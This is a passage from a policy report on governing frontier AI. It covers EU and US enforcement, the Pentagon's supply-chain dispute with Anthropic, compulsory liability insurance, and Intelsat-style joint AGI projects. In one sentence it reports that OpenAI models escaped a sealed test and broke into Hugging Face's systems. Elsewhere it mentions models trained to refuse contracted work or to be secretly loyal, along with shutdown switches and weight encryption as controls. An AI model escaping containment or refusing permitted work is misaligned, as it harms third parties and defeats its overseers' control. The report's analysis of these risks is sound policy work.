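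The bill keeps part of the states' role as a check by letting state attorneys general who opt in sue developers under the federal rules. But a lawsuit by the US Attorney General would pause state lawsuits over the same violations, and they could resume only if the court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision. A US Attorney General who favoured the developer might sue, accept a small penalty in a binding judgement and end the stronger state cases.

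States seem more useful enforcing rules independently than writing fifty technical rulebooks. A national minimum would address much of the industry's complaint, provided that states could enforce it without federal interference and fill the gaps it left. Section 9 may still change as the sponsors rewrite the bill.

### How the European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act spreads oversight of frontier AI among more bodies than the FRONTIER Act would. The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

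| Who | Role | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | Demands documents and tests models; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its developer | EU courts can review decisions and cancel fines |
| National authorities | Supervise most AI products in their own countries, such as hiring software | Depend on the AI Office for most action against the underlying model |
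| Scientific panel of independent experts | Advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model | Can't punish a developer or stop a model |
| European standards bodies | Write technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance | The Commission requests the standards and decides whether to recognise them |
| Code of practice | Describes how developers can meet their duties | Voluntary, though the duties themselves are not |

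These bodies have to work together. If a German authority investigating a hiring tool can't get information about the model behind it, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. If the expert panel finds that the model creates a concrete danger across the EU, it can alert the AI Office, which can then investigate. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to test a model, so the developer doesn't choose them. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

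Independent experts led the drafting of the code, with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. This brought in knowledge the Commission lacked, but also gave the industry a chance to influence the rules. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had better access to the drafters than other participants did. Most leading developers signed the finished code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they obey the law.

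The EU therefore divides expertise and rule-writing more than final authority. For frontier models, the Commission approves the code, investigates developers and decides whether to fine them. The AI Office is not an independent agency, and the Commission that oversees it also negotiates trade with the United States. The Commission could treat an American developer leniently to secure a trade deal, or punish one to gain leverage. EU courts can correct an unjustified fine much more easily than a decision not to investigate. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it uses them.

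### Public testers without power to punish

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models but can't regulate them. Both began in 2023 as AI safety institutes. Each sits inside a government department and gets access to unreleased models mainly through agreements with developers. Neither can require a developer to hand over a model, fine a company or block a release.

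That weakness has some advantages. A developer risks less by showing a flaw to a tester who can't punish it, and both can concentrate on fixing the flaw. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day.

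Voluntary access works less well when the problems testers find are expensive to fix. A developer that expects a bad result could give the testers less time, withhold its internal safety research or release the model before they finish. The testers could warn ministers, but the ministers would need some other legal power to intervene.

The two institutes differ most in resources. Britain gave its institute an initial £100 million, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. Both also depend on whichever government is in power. The Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025 and shifted its emphasis from safety towards security and competition with other countries. Congress could make a public tester harder to redirect by creating it in law, with a protected budget and a right of access. It could still leave the power to punish with another body.

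### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The label lets the military exclude suppliers that might compromise its systems. The case is evidence of how officials use broad powers against an AI company, although it concerned military purchasing rather than a dangerous model.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the American defence department began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

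On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even on civilian work. In early March the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

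Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained about its hostility in the press. Michael later added that Anthropic had wanted officers to call it for permission before making an exception to its bans. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, accepts that judges must be able to review such decisions, but argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military faces serious uncertainty when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is also an argument about democracy, because Anthropic's executives are not elected.

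Anthropic answered that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. It presented evidence that it couldn't see the military's prompts or change a model after delivery, and it had offered to help the department switch to another supplier. It believed the government was punishing it for its opinions on AI safety.

The California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one of the two designations on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found that the wider measures were illegal retaliation for the company's speech and that the government should have given it a chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than similar AI models. An email from Michael also weakened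 the government's case. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, he wrote to Anthropic about a possible contract and said that "we are very close here".

The challenge to the other designation went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because that designation rested on a different law, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief. In April the judges refused to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military AI during a conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and the contract permitted,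 according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The courts disagreed partly because the laws differ. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority decided that a supplier's motives didn't matter. The courts also focused on different technical questions. Lin stressed that Anthropic couldn't alter a model once the military had it, whereas Katsas worried about restrictions the company might train into a model before delivery. Lin had noted that the department tests each new model before using it, which should reveal some unwanted refusals but perhaps not all.

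Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law didn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims, although Lin had accepted similar claims about the government's other actions.

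On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Under the September decision, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it in defence work. The California ruling against the wider bans still stood at that point, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

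The law in the California case had limits similar to those in section 8. It required Hegseth to put his reasons in writing, find that milder measures weren't reasonably available, and notify Congress. He did write to Congress, but neither his letters nor the department's records showed which milder measures it had considered, and the department later conceded that it had made procedural errors. In the Washington case, the majority treated missing procedural steps as harmless because taking them wouldn't have changed the decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Written limits on an official therefore depend on courts being willing to enforce them.

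Anthropic got its first court order against the government 27 days after Trump's announcement. A developer facing a provisional order under section 8 might be unable to go to court at that stage, and its later challenge would have to start in Washington, under the appeals court that upheld Anthropic's designation. The section's rule against using other powers wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon objected to the company as a supplier and didn't claim that Claude posed a catastrophic risk. To prevent a similar dispute, Congress would also have to limit the purchasing laws, for example by letting the military refuse a developer's products without punishing companies that use them in civilian work.

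## Insurers price and police the risk

Compulsory insurance would give the job of judging AI models to companies that lose money when they misjudge one, whereas officials usually don't. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sets out a scheme in which every frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance, which pays the people a company harms. An insurer that underestimated the danger would charge too little and lose money on claims, while one that overestimated it would lose the client to a cheaper rival.

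Weil wants insurers to do the work that the American bills give to IVOs, because he expects IVOs to be lenient with the developers that hire them. An insurer could employ the same experts as an IVO or pay an outside firm to do the testing. Developers would get no safe harbour. He thinks Congress could make the change by amending the FRONTIER Act.

One of Weil's examples is Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on electrical goods. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because they paid when buildings burned and so needed honest tests. Manufacturers pay for the tests today. He thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want it to be safe.

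Frontier AI can harm people who never bought it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the damage, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the think tank CSIS.

### From a liability rule to a private veto

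Liability insurance pays only what a company legally owes, so the scheme needs a law that makes developers liable for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, current American law requires a victim to show that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Few precautions for frontier models are well established yet.

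Under strict liability, a developer would pay for certain harms even if it had not been careless. Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, favours this for a narrow set of catastrophes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). When victims have to prove carelessness, an insurer can save money by making it harder to prove. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout says that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company. This reduced the risk of a lawsuit, but the company learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

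The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld objects to strict liability in an abstract posted on LexBlog. He argues that many injured people already have health insurance, so they would pay twice for the same protection, through their premiums and through higher prices. This objection is strongest for ordinary injuries and matters less for a rule limited to rare catastrophes.

Once developers are liable, the government sets the minimum cover and checks that insurers can pay claims. Weil stresses that neither job requires officials to judge whether a model is safe. The insurer does that through underwriting, its assessment of the risk before it agrees to a policy and sets the price. It could look at the computing power behind a model, the results of safety tests and how widely customers use it. Insurers charge more for what they can't assess, so a developer could lower its premium by giving testers better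 access.

A policy would typically last a year and cover the whole company. Routine model updates wouldn't require a new policy, but a new frontier training run would trigger a fresh assessment, as would a decision to let anyone download a model previously kept on the company's own servers. The insurer could also make cover conditional on specific safeguards.

If the law forbids a developer to operate without insurance, an insurer that refuses to provide it has a veto. Weil accepts this, and he thinks the system is working when a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium. But a public authority would still have to stop a developer that carried on uninsured.

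Insurers would therefore gain the powers to write technical rules, inspect developers and, in effect, approve their work. The power to set goals would change too, because a legislature that requires $2 billion of cover hasn't specified how much danger the public will accept. A rich developer could pay a high premium and run a risk that voters would have banned.

### How a lower premium pays for a safety measure

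The numbers in this example are invented. A developer must carry $1 billion of cover, and the main danger is that a model escapes during testing and damages other companies' systems. Better containment would halve the chance of such an accident. The insurer adds 50% to expected claims for its costs, profit and reserves.

| | Ordinary containment | Better containment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $1 billion claim in a year | 2% | 1% |
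| Expected claims per year | $20 million | $10 million |
| Annual premium | $30 million | $15 million |

Better containment saves the developer $15 million a year in premiums, so it is worth buying at $12 million. An uninsured start-up with only $300 million to lose would probably not buy it, because halving the risk would reduce its own expected loss by 1% of $300 million, or $3 million.

If the insurer can't tell whether the containment works, it would charge the same premium either way. The developer would then have little reason to spend the $12 million, since the insurer would pay for an accident. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

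The premium also reflects only what the policy would pay. If the accident would really do $5 billion of damage, better containment prevents $50 million of expected harm a year and would be worth having at $40 million. But a $15 million discount on the premium wouldn't cover that cost, so the developer would need enough of its own assets at stake to justify spending the other $25 million.

### Steam boilers and nuclear reactors

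Insurers have combined cover with inspection since the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat Sultana and killed more than 1,000 people. Its engineers examined boilers before the company insured them, and the policy included periodic inspections afterwards.

Boilers kept exploding, partly because insurance was optional and manufacturers followed no common standard. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote binding rules for boiler construction, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. Boilers were also easier to insure than frontier AI is. There were thousands of them, so insurers could learn which designs failed, and one explosion didn't set off others across the country.

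Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI in the size of the possible loss. In the 1950s private insurers wouldn't cover enough of the risk for power companies to build reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for an accident at $560 million. Private insurers supplied $60 million of that, and the government promised the rest. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry.

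A power company must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each large nuclear site. If an accident costs more, every owner of a large reactor must contribute up to roughly $165 million per reactor. These two layers total about $16 billion, and the Price-Anderson Act caps liability at that amount. Victims of a worse accident would depend on Congress for more.

The insurers also inspect the plants. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, a joint body that provides the first layer of coverage, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts each plant's premium according to an engineering score. He gives the insurers considerable credit for the safety of American reactors, but their influence is hard to separate from that of INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

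The industry pool gives each reactor owner a stake in the safety of the others, but the liability cap weakens every owner's interest in preventing the worst accidents. CSIS notes that reactors are few and in known places, and that one federal agency regulates them. A fault in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and officials might struggle to decide which losses came from the same accident.

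### What insurers were selling in 2026

In 2026 many insurers were trying to stop covering AI risk. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, issued forms, effective in January, that exclude harm from generative AI. More than 60 insurance groups asked state regulators to let them use AI exclusions, and CSIS cites an April report that regulators had approved over 80% of requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because the person suing it alleged that AI was used.

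Some of these companies may never use the exclusions. AIG got permission but said it had no current plans to apply them. Two leading scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that fears about uninsurable AI were exaggerated or unwarranted, since insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies. CSIS is more worried and wants governments to license IVOs so that insurers can see what they are covering. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, sponsored the CSIS research.

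Insurers were also introducing policies for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. AIUC's customers must meet its safety standard, and outside evaluators check their compliance every quarter. Google has arranged cover with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re through its cloud business, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*.

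In March, Munich Re's HSB division, the successor to the Hartford boiler company, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses. AI Central's *The coverage gap* gives one of HSB's examples, a chatbot that writes faulty installation instructions for an appliance and causes water damage. Such policies help insurers learn about everyday mistakes but give them little practice in judging whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid.

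Frontier developers had little cover. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. A captive would defeat Weil's purpose, because no outsider would lose money by misjudging the risk.

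Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. It would cost 6–10% of the insured amount per year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He doubts that the market would offer cover much above $500 million without government intervention.

### Can insurers judge the risk?

Abraham and another insurance scholar, Daniel Schwarcz, doubt that insurers often work as regulators. Much of what insurers do to make customers careful, such as inspecting them or leaving them to pay part of each loss, only offsets the carelessness that insurance encourages. To improve safety, an insurer would have to make its customers more careful than they would be without insurance. Trout reports their argument that competition discourages insurers from trying, because if one insurer pays to find out how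 customers can avoid accidents, its rivals can offer those safer customers a lower premium.

Cyber insurance is the best recent test of whether insurers reduce the risks they cover. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) judge in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it did little to reduce risk. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. Many avoided more thorough checks for fear of annoying clients. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose unexpectedly, so insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

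Cyber insurance is an awkward example for Weil because insurers with their own money at stake still felt pressure to go easy on the customers who chose them. On the shortage of data, he responds that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, and that they covered satellite launches before any satellite had a loss record. That explains how a market can start, but not how an insurer would know which safeguards deserve a discount.

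Trout replies more convincingly here that testers can attack a live AI model cheaply, whereas nobody could melt down a reactor as a test. Cyber insurers have also improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and require measures such as multi-factor authentication. As evidence that insurers can price rare disasters, Trout notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected one serious incident in about 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report estimated one in 20,000 years, and the insurers' figure proved much closer to what happened. But that is one success, and Trout also finds that insurers before 2001 failed to foresee the scale of terrorism losses, as they later did with business closures in the pandemic.

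Trout argues that even crude premiums could do some good if they rise with the scale of a developer's activity, because developers would then have a reason to expand more slowly. But a careful company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, so the premium would discourage growth without rewarding safety. Schwarcz and Wolff would start by making companies report incidents, which would give insurers and public regulators better data.

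If many companies had to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, Trout expects insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes and rely on later claims to work out the right price. He would instead require only the few frontier developers to insure, for $2 billion or more, against named catastrophes, and would ban captive insurers. An insurer that could lose $2 billion in one accident has to assess the risk before any claims arrive.

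### Losses too large to insure

Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies have no more than about $20 billion of cover. American property and casualty insurers together have around $1.1 trillion of spare capital to back all their policies. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil accepts that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more.

Trout's $20 billion limit weakens Weil's argument that compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay court judgements than developers have themselves. That may be true of a start-up, but Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could each pay $20 billion, so their insurance would run out before their own assets did. Trout still wants these companies to buy insurance, because an outside insurer isn't competing with them for market share and is less likely to share their optimism.

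Insurers can usually survive large losses by covering many customers who are unlikely to file claims at the same time. AI weakens this protection. If 1,000 businesses used the same faulty model and each lost $10 million, the total would be $10 billion. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, would face the same problem because many insurers would file claims at once.

Weil concedes that for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it would go bankrupt in the catastrophe whatever premium it had charged. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. He also expects containment that prevents a repeat of the Hugging Face attack to help against worse accidents.

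Shared residual liability could raise more money by making each developer pay part of the damage from a catastrophe that any of them caused, much as nuclear reactor owners do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that this would give rivals a reason to monitor one another and share safety research. AIUC and co-authors, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, outlined a version in July 2026 with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS would add government funding above that, but only once there is enough data to design that funding well.

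AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds as another source of capital. Investors would put money in a protected fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their investment if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. None of these schemes would come close to paying for another pandemic.

Weil proposes punishing near misses to deter harm that no court could compensate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careless containment creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but nobody could collect the $10 trillion. The same carelessness also creates a 1% chance of a smaller accident that a court can handle. If the court added $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would face an expected cost of 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, which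 would give it a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe.

The calculation requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the damages would be ten times too low. The U.S. Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for the actual harm, so a $1 million accident would seldom support a $1 billion penalty. California and New York generally forbid insurance against punitive damages. Where that rule applied, the threat of punitive damages might still deter the developer, but the insurer would have no reason to include it in the premium. A catastrophe could also happen without an earlier near miss for a court to punish.

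### A veto in few hands

Trout expects his preferred requirement to produce a single insurer, which he considers an advantage. That insurer would have no rivals to profit from its safety research, and developers couldn't escape its demands by switching. But the arrangement that best answers Abraham and Schwarcz's argument would also give one private body a veto over every frontier developer in the country.

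Even if there are several insurers, a few large reinsurers might hold much of the power, because an insurer can't offer billions in cover unless others share the risk. Managers at insurers and reinsurers answer to shareholders. State insurance regulators mostly check that insurers can pay claims and treat customers fairly, and don't usually decide which risks an insurer must accept.

Governments can exploit such a bottleneck. In 2012 the United States and European countries denied tankers carrying Iranian oil the liability insurance that most major oil ports require, and CSIS reports that Iran's exports fell sharply. A government that wanted to punish an AI company could quietly press its insurer to drop it. The Supreme Court considered a similar accusation in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) and held unanimously that officials may not coerce insurers into punishing a group for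 its views. A developer would still have to prove that the pressure occurred.

Trout proposes two forms for the single insurer. One is a joint underwriting association, in which the government would make insurance companies pool their money and offer cover. He prefers the other, a mutual, which is a non-profit insurer that the developers would own together. Its members would share any surplus and could lend it their engineers. He believes no single developer would control its board.

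A mutual would raise the same cartel concern as an industry standards body, because a newcomer would need cover from an insurer that its rivals owned. Federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules, but not boycotts, so according to Trout the mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer. It might still quote the newcomer a premium that only the established companies could afford.

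## Governments and companies share control of AI development

Licensing, inspection and insurance all leave a developer in control of its model. A joint project would divide that control among several governments or companies. Publicly owned AI would leave companies in control of their models but add a public competitor.

Most proposals for a joint project concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people are paid for. They are often modelled on the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite network, because AGI, like satellite communication, would mainly have commercial uses.

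### Intelsat's founding terms

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Telecommunications companies and the general public each held half its shares, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. The government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build its own monopoly, serving only rich countries.

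The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Each government could sign the operating terms itself or name a public or private body to sign for it. France signed as a government, Britain signed through its Postmaster General, and the United States signed through Comsat, a private company that voted alongside states.

Members owned the satellites and voted in proportion to what they paid towards an estimated cost of $200 million. Shares were based on forecasts of how much each country would use the system. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61% for Comsat, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, 3.75% for Canada, 2.75% for Australia and 2% for Japan. Smaller European members held the rest.

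The governing committee tried to agree unanimously and otherwise decided by majority. Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone if members with another 8.5 points attended. But fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, user charges and large contracts, needed the largest member's points plus another 12.5, or 73.5 in all at the start. Comsat needed allies such as Britain and France for these decisions, while the other members had only 39 points between them and could pass nothing without Comsat.

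Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, too few to give Comsat the 12.5 it needed from other members. But if the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for some decisions about the first satellites fell to 8.5 points. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

New members could receive no more than 17% of the shares in total, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion, so Comsat's 61% could fall no lower than about 50.6% (83% of 61%). Comsat also managed the system day to day, but needed the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000. Every member could use, within the system and without paying royalties, inventions from the jointly funded work, except inventions concerning rockets and launches.

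Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969. Forethought notes its members made most decisions unanimously in practice.

The United States had obtained these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973, no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could therefore overrule the United States. An assembly in which each country had one vote considered general policy. Comsat lost its role as manager by 1979.

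### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these terms in a draft treaty. The project's founders would be nine democracies that already share intelligence or supply essential parts of the chip industry.

| | Intelsat in 1964 | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The US, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries | The US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea |
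| US votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority | Simple majority |
| Major decisions | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 points, sometimes 8.5 | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Companies | Could vote if a government named them as its signatory | Could buy shares but not vote |
| Who builds the technology | Contractors | One or more AI companies under contract |
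| Permanent terms | Negotiations began in 1969 | Due within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner |

Major decisions would include which company builds the AI, whose values and instructions it follows, and when to release it. Members would agree to get the project's approval before training any model outside it with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Countries that stayed out but accepted this limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some models. Countries that refused the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members.

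The United States would host half the data centres, so it might be tempted to seize them once AGI existed. To guard against this, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and distribute the parts among the founders. Six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. Forethought includes this encryption only if it proves technically feasible. Without it, the other founders would be less able to enforce the results of their votes.

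American allies would have more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, when the United States could build satellites without European help. Today's AI chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But it's harder to separate civilian and military uses of AGI than of satellites. Intelsat's members could leave secret military communications to their armed forces' own satellites, while the same general AI model could plan both delivery routes and bombing campaigns.

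The promise to renegotiate would also be harder to trust. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up future control that it thought it would lose anyway. A lead in AI could grow instead, if AI keeps raising the rate of growth. The members would then negotiate the permanent terms when the strongest of them needed its partners least.

### Why vote shares aren't power

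In a voting body, a member with 49% of the votes sometimes has no more influence than one with 1%. The Shapley-Shubik index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, measures each member's influence. The calculation covers every order in which the members could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose votes first bring the coalition up to the required total. A member's power is the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal.

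Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1. Three members can line up in six orders.

| Order of joining | Pivotal if a decision needs more than 50 votes | Pivotal if it needs two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B |
| A, C, B | C | B |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | A | A |
| C, A, B | A | B |
| C, B, A | A | A |

In the second row, A has 50 votes, so it needs only C's single vote for a majority. If the rule requires two-thirds, A and C's 51 votes are not enough, and they also need B's support.

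Under majority rule, A is pivotal in four of the six orders and has an index of 2/3, while B and C each have 1/6. B pays for almost half the project but has no more power than C, because either one can give A a majority, and B and C together have only 50 votes, too few to pass anything without A. Under a two-thirds rule, A and B are each pivotal in three orders and have an index of 1/2. C has no power, because every decision needs both A and B, and their votes are enough to pass it.

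A country negotiating to join a project should therefore ask which coalitions can win, as well as how many votes it will get. Raising the threshold from a majority to two-thirds would triple B's power without changing its share, but C's vote could then never affect the result. The index assumes that every order is equally likely, which is unrealistic if some members are close allies, but it does identify votes like C's.

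By this measure, the United States would have all the power over ordinary decisions in the proposed AGI project. With 52% of the votes, it would always be the member that completes a majority, whatever order the founders vote in, so the other founders would each have an index of zero.

The United States' power over major decisions would depend on whether the required two-thirds majority is calculated from all shares or only from the votes that countries hold, which the proposal doesn't specify. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but couldn't vote. If they bought the full 23% and only countries' votes counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The proposal's separate requirement that six founders agree would prevent this, but the voting rule in the draft treaty omits it. Any final treaty should include that requirement or calculate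 the two-thirds from all shares.

A high voting threshold isn't always safer. If releasing a model and recalling it both require two-thirds of the votes, a member with slightly more than a third can block the release of a dangerous model, but can also block the recall of one already in use. Members worried mainly about accidents could require broad agreement to release a model but let a few members suspend it.

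### One Western project or several

All this assumes that governments should merge AI development into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, although it calls the question very uncertain. It bases this conclusion on how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single Western project would end the pressure on rival companies to cut safety work. But some racing could continue between teams inside the project, and regulation could also slow separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies look for flaws in one another's products and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

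The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time for caution. The United States could stop for six months to fix a problem and still be ahead if it led by a year, but not if it led by three months. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the American supply of chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

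The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and perhaps sooner. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker groups from stealing a model than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. Governments could also protect several companies without merging them, or require the companies to protect themselves.

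Merging the leading Western AI companies into one project would more clearly concentrate power. No Western rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing in the project, such as training a model to be secretly loyal to one person. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, leaving everyone else further behind. It would also work more closely with the US government, and a president could monitor and control one project more easily than five companies.

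Good design could reduce these dangers. For example, the project might do only the basic training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought doubts that such rules would survive once the project became powerful, because its leaders could abandon them, whereas a company with competitors can't so easily stop serving its customers. This difference is the main reason Forethought leans against merging.

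They also reject the argument that rising costs make a merger inevitable. If AGI earned $300 billion and cost $100 billion to develop, two projects could split the revenue and each still make a profit after paying the full development cost. To keep one project from getting too far ahead, governments could require the leader to sell cheap access to its models, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much computing power.

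### The case for a shared monopoly

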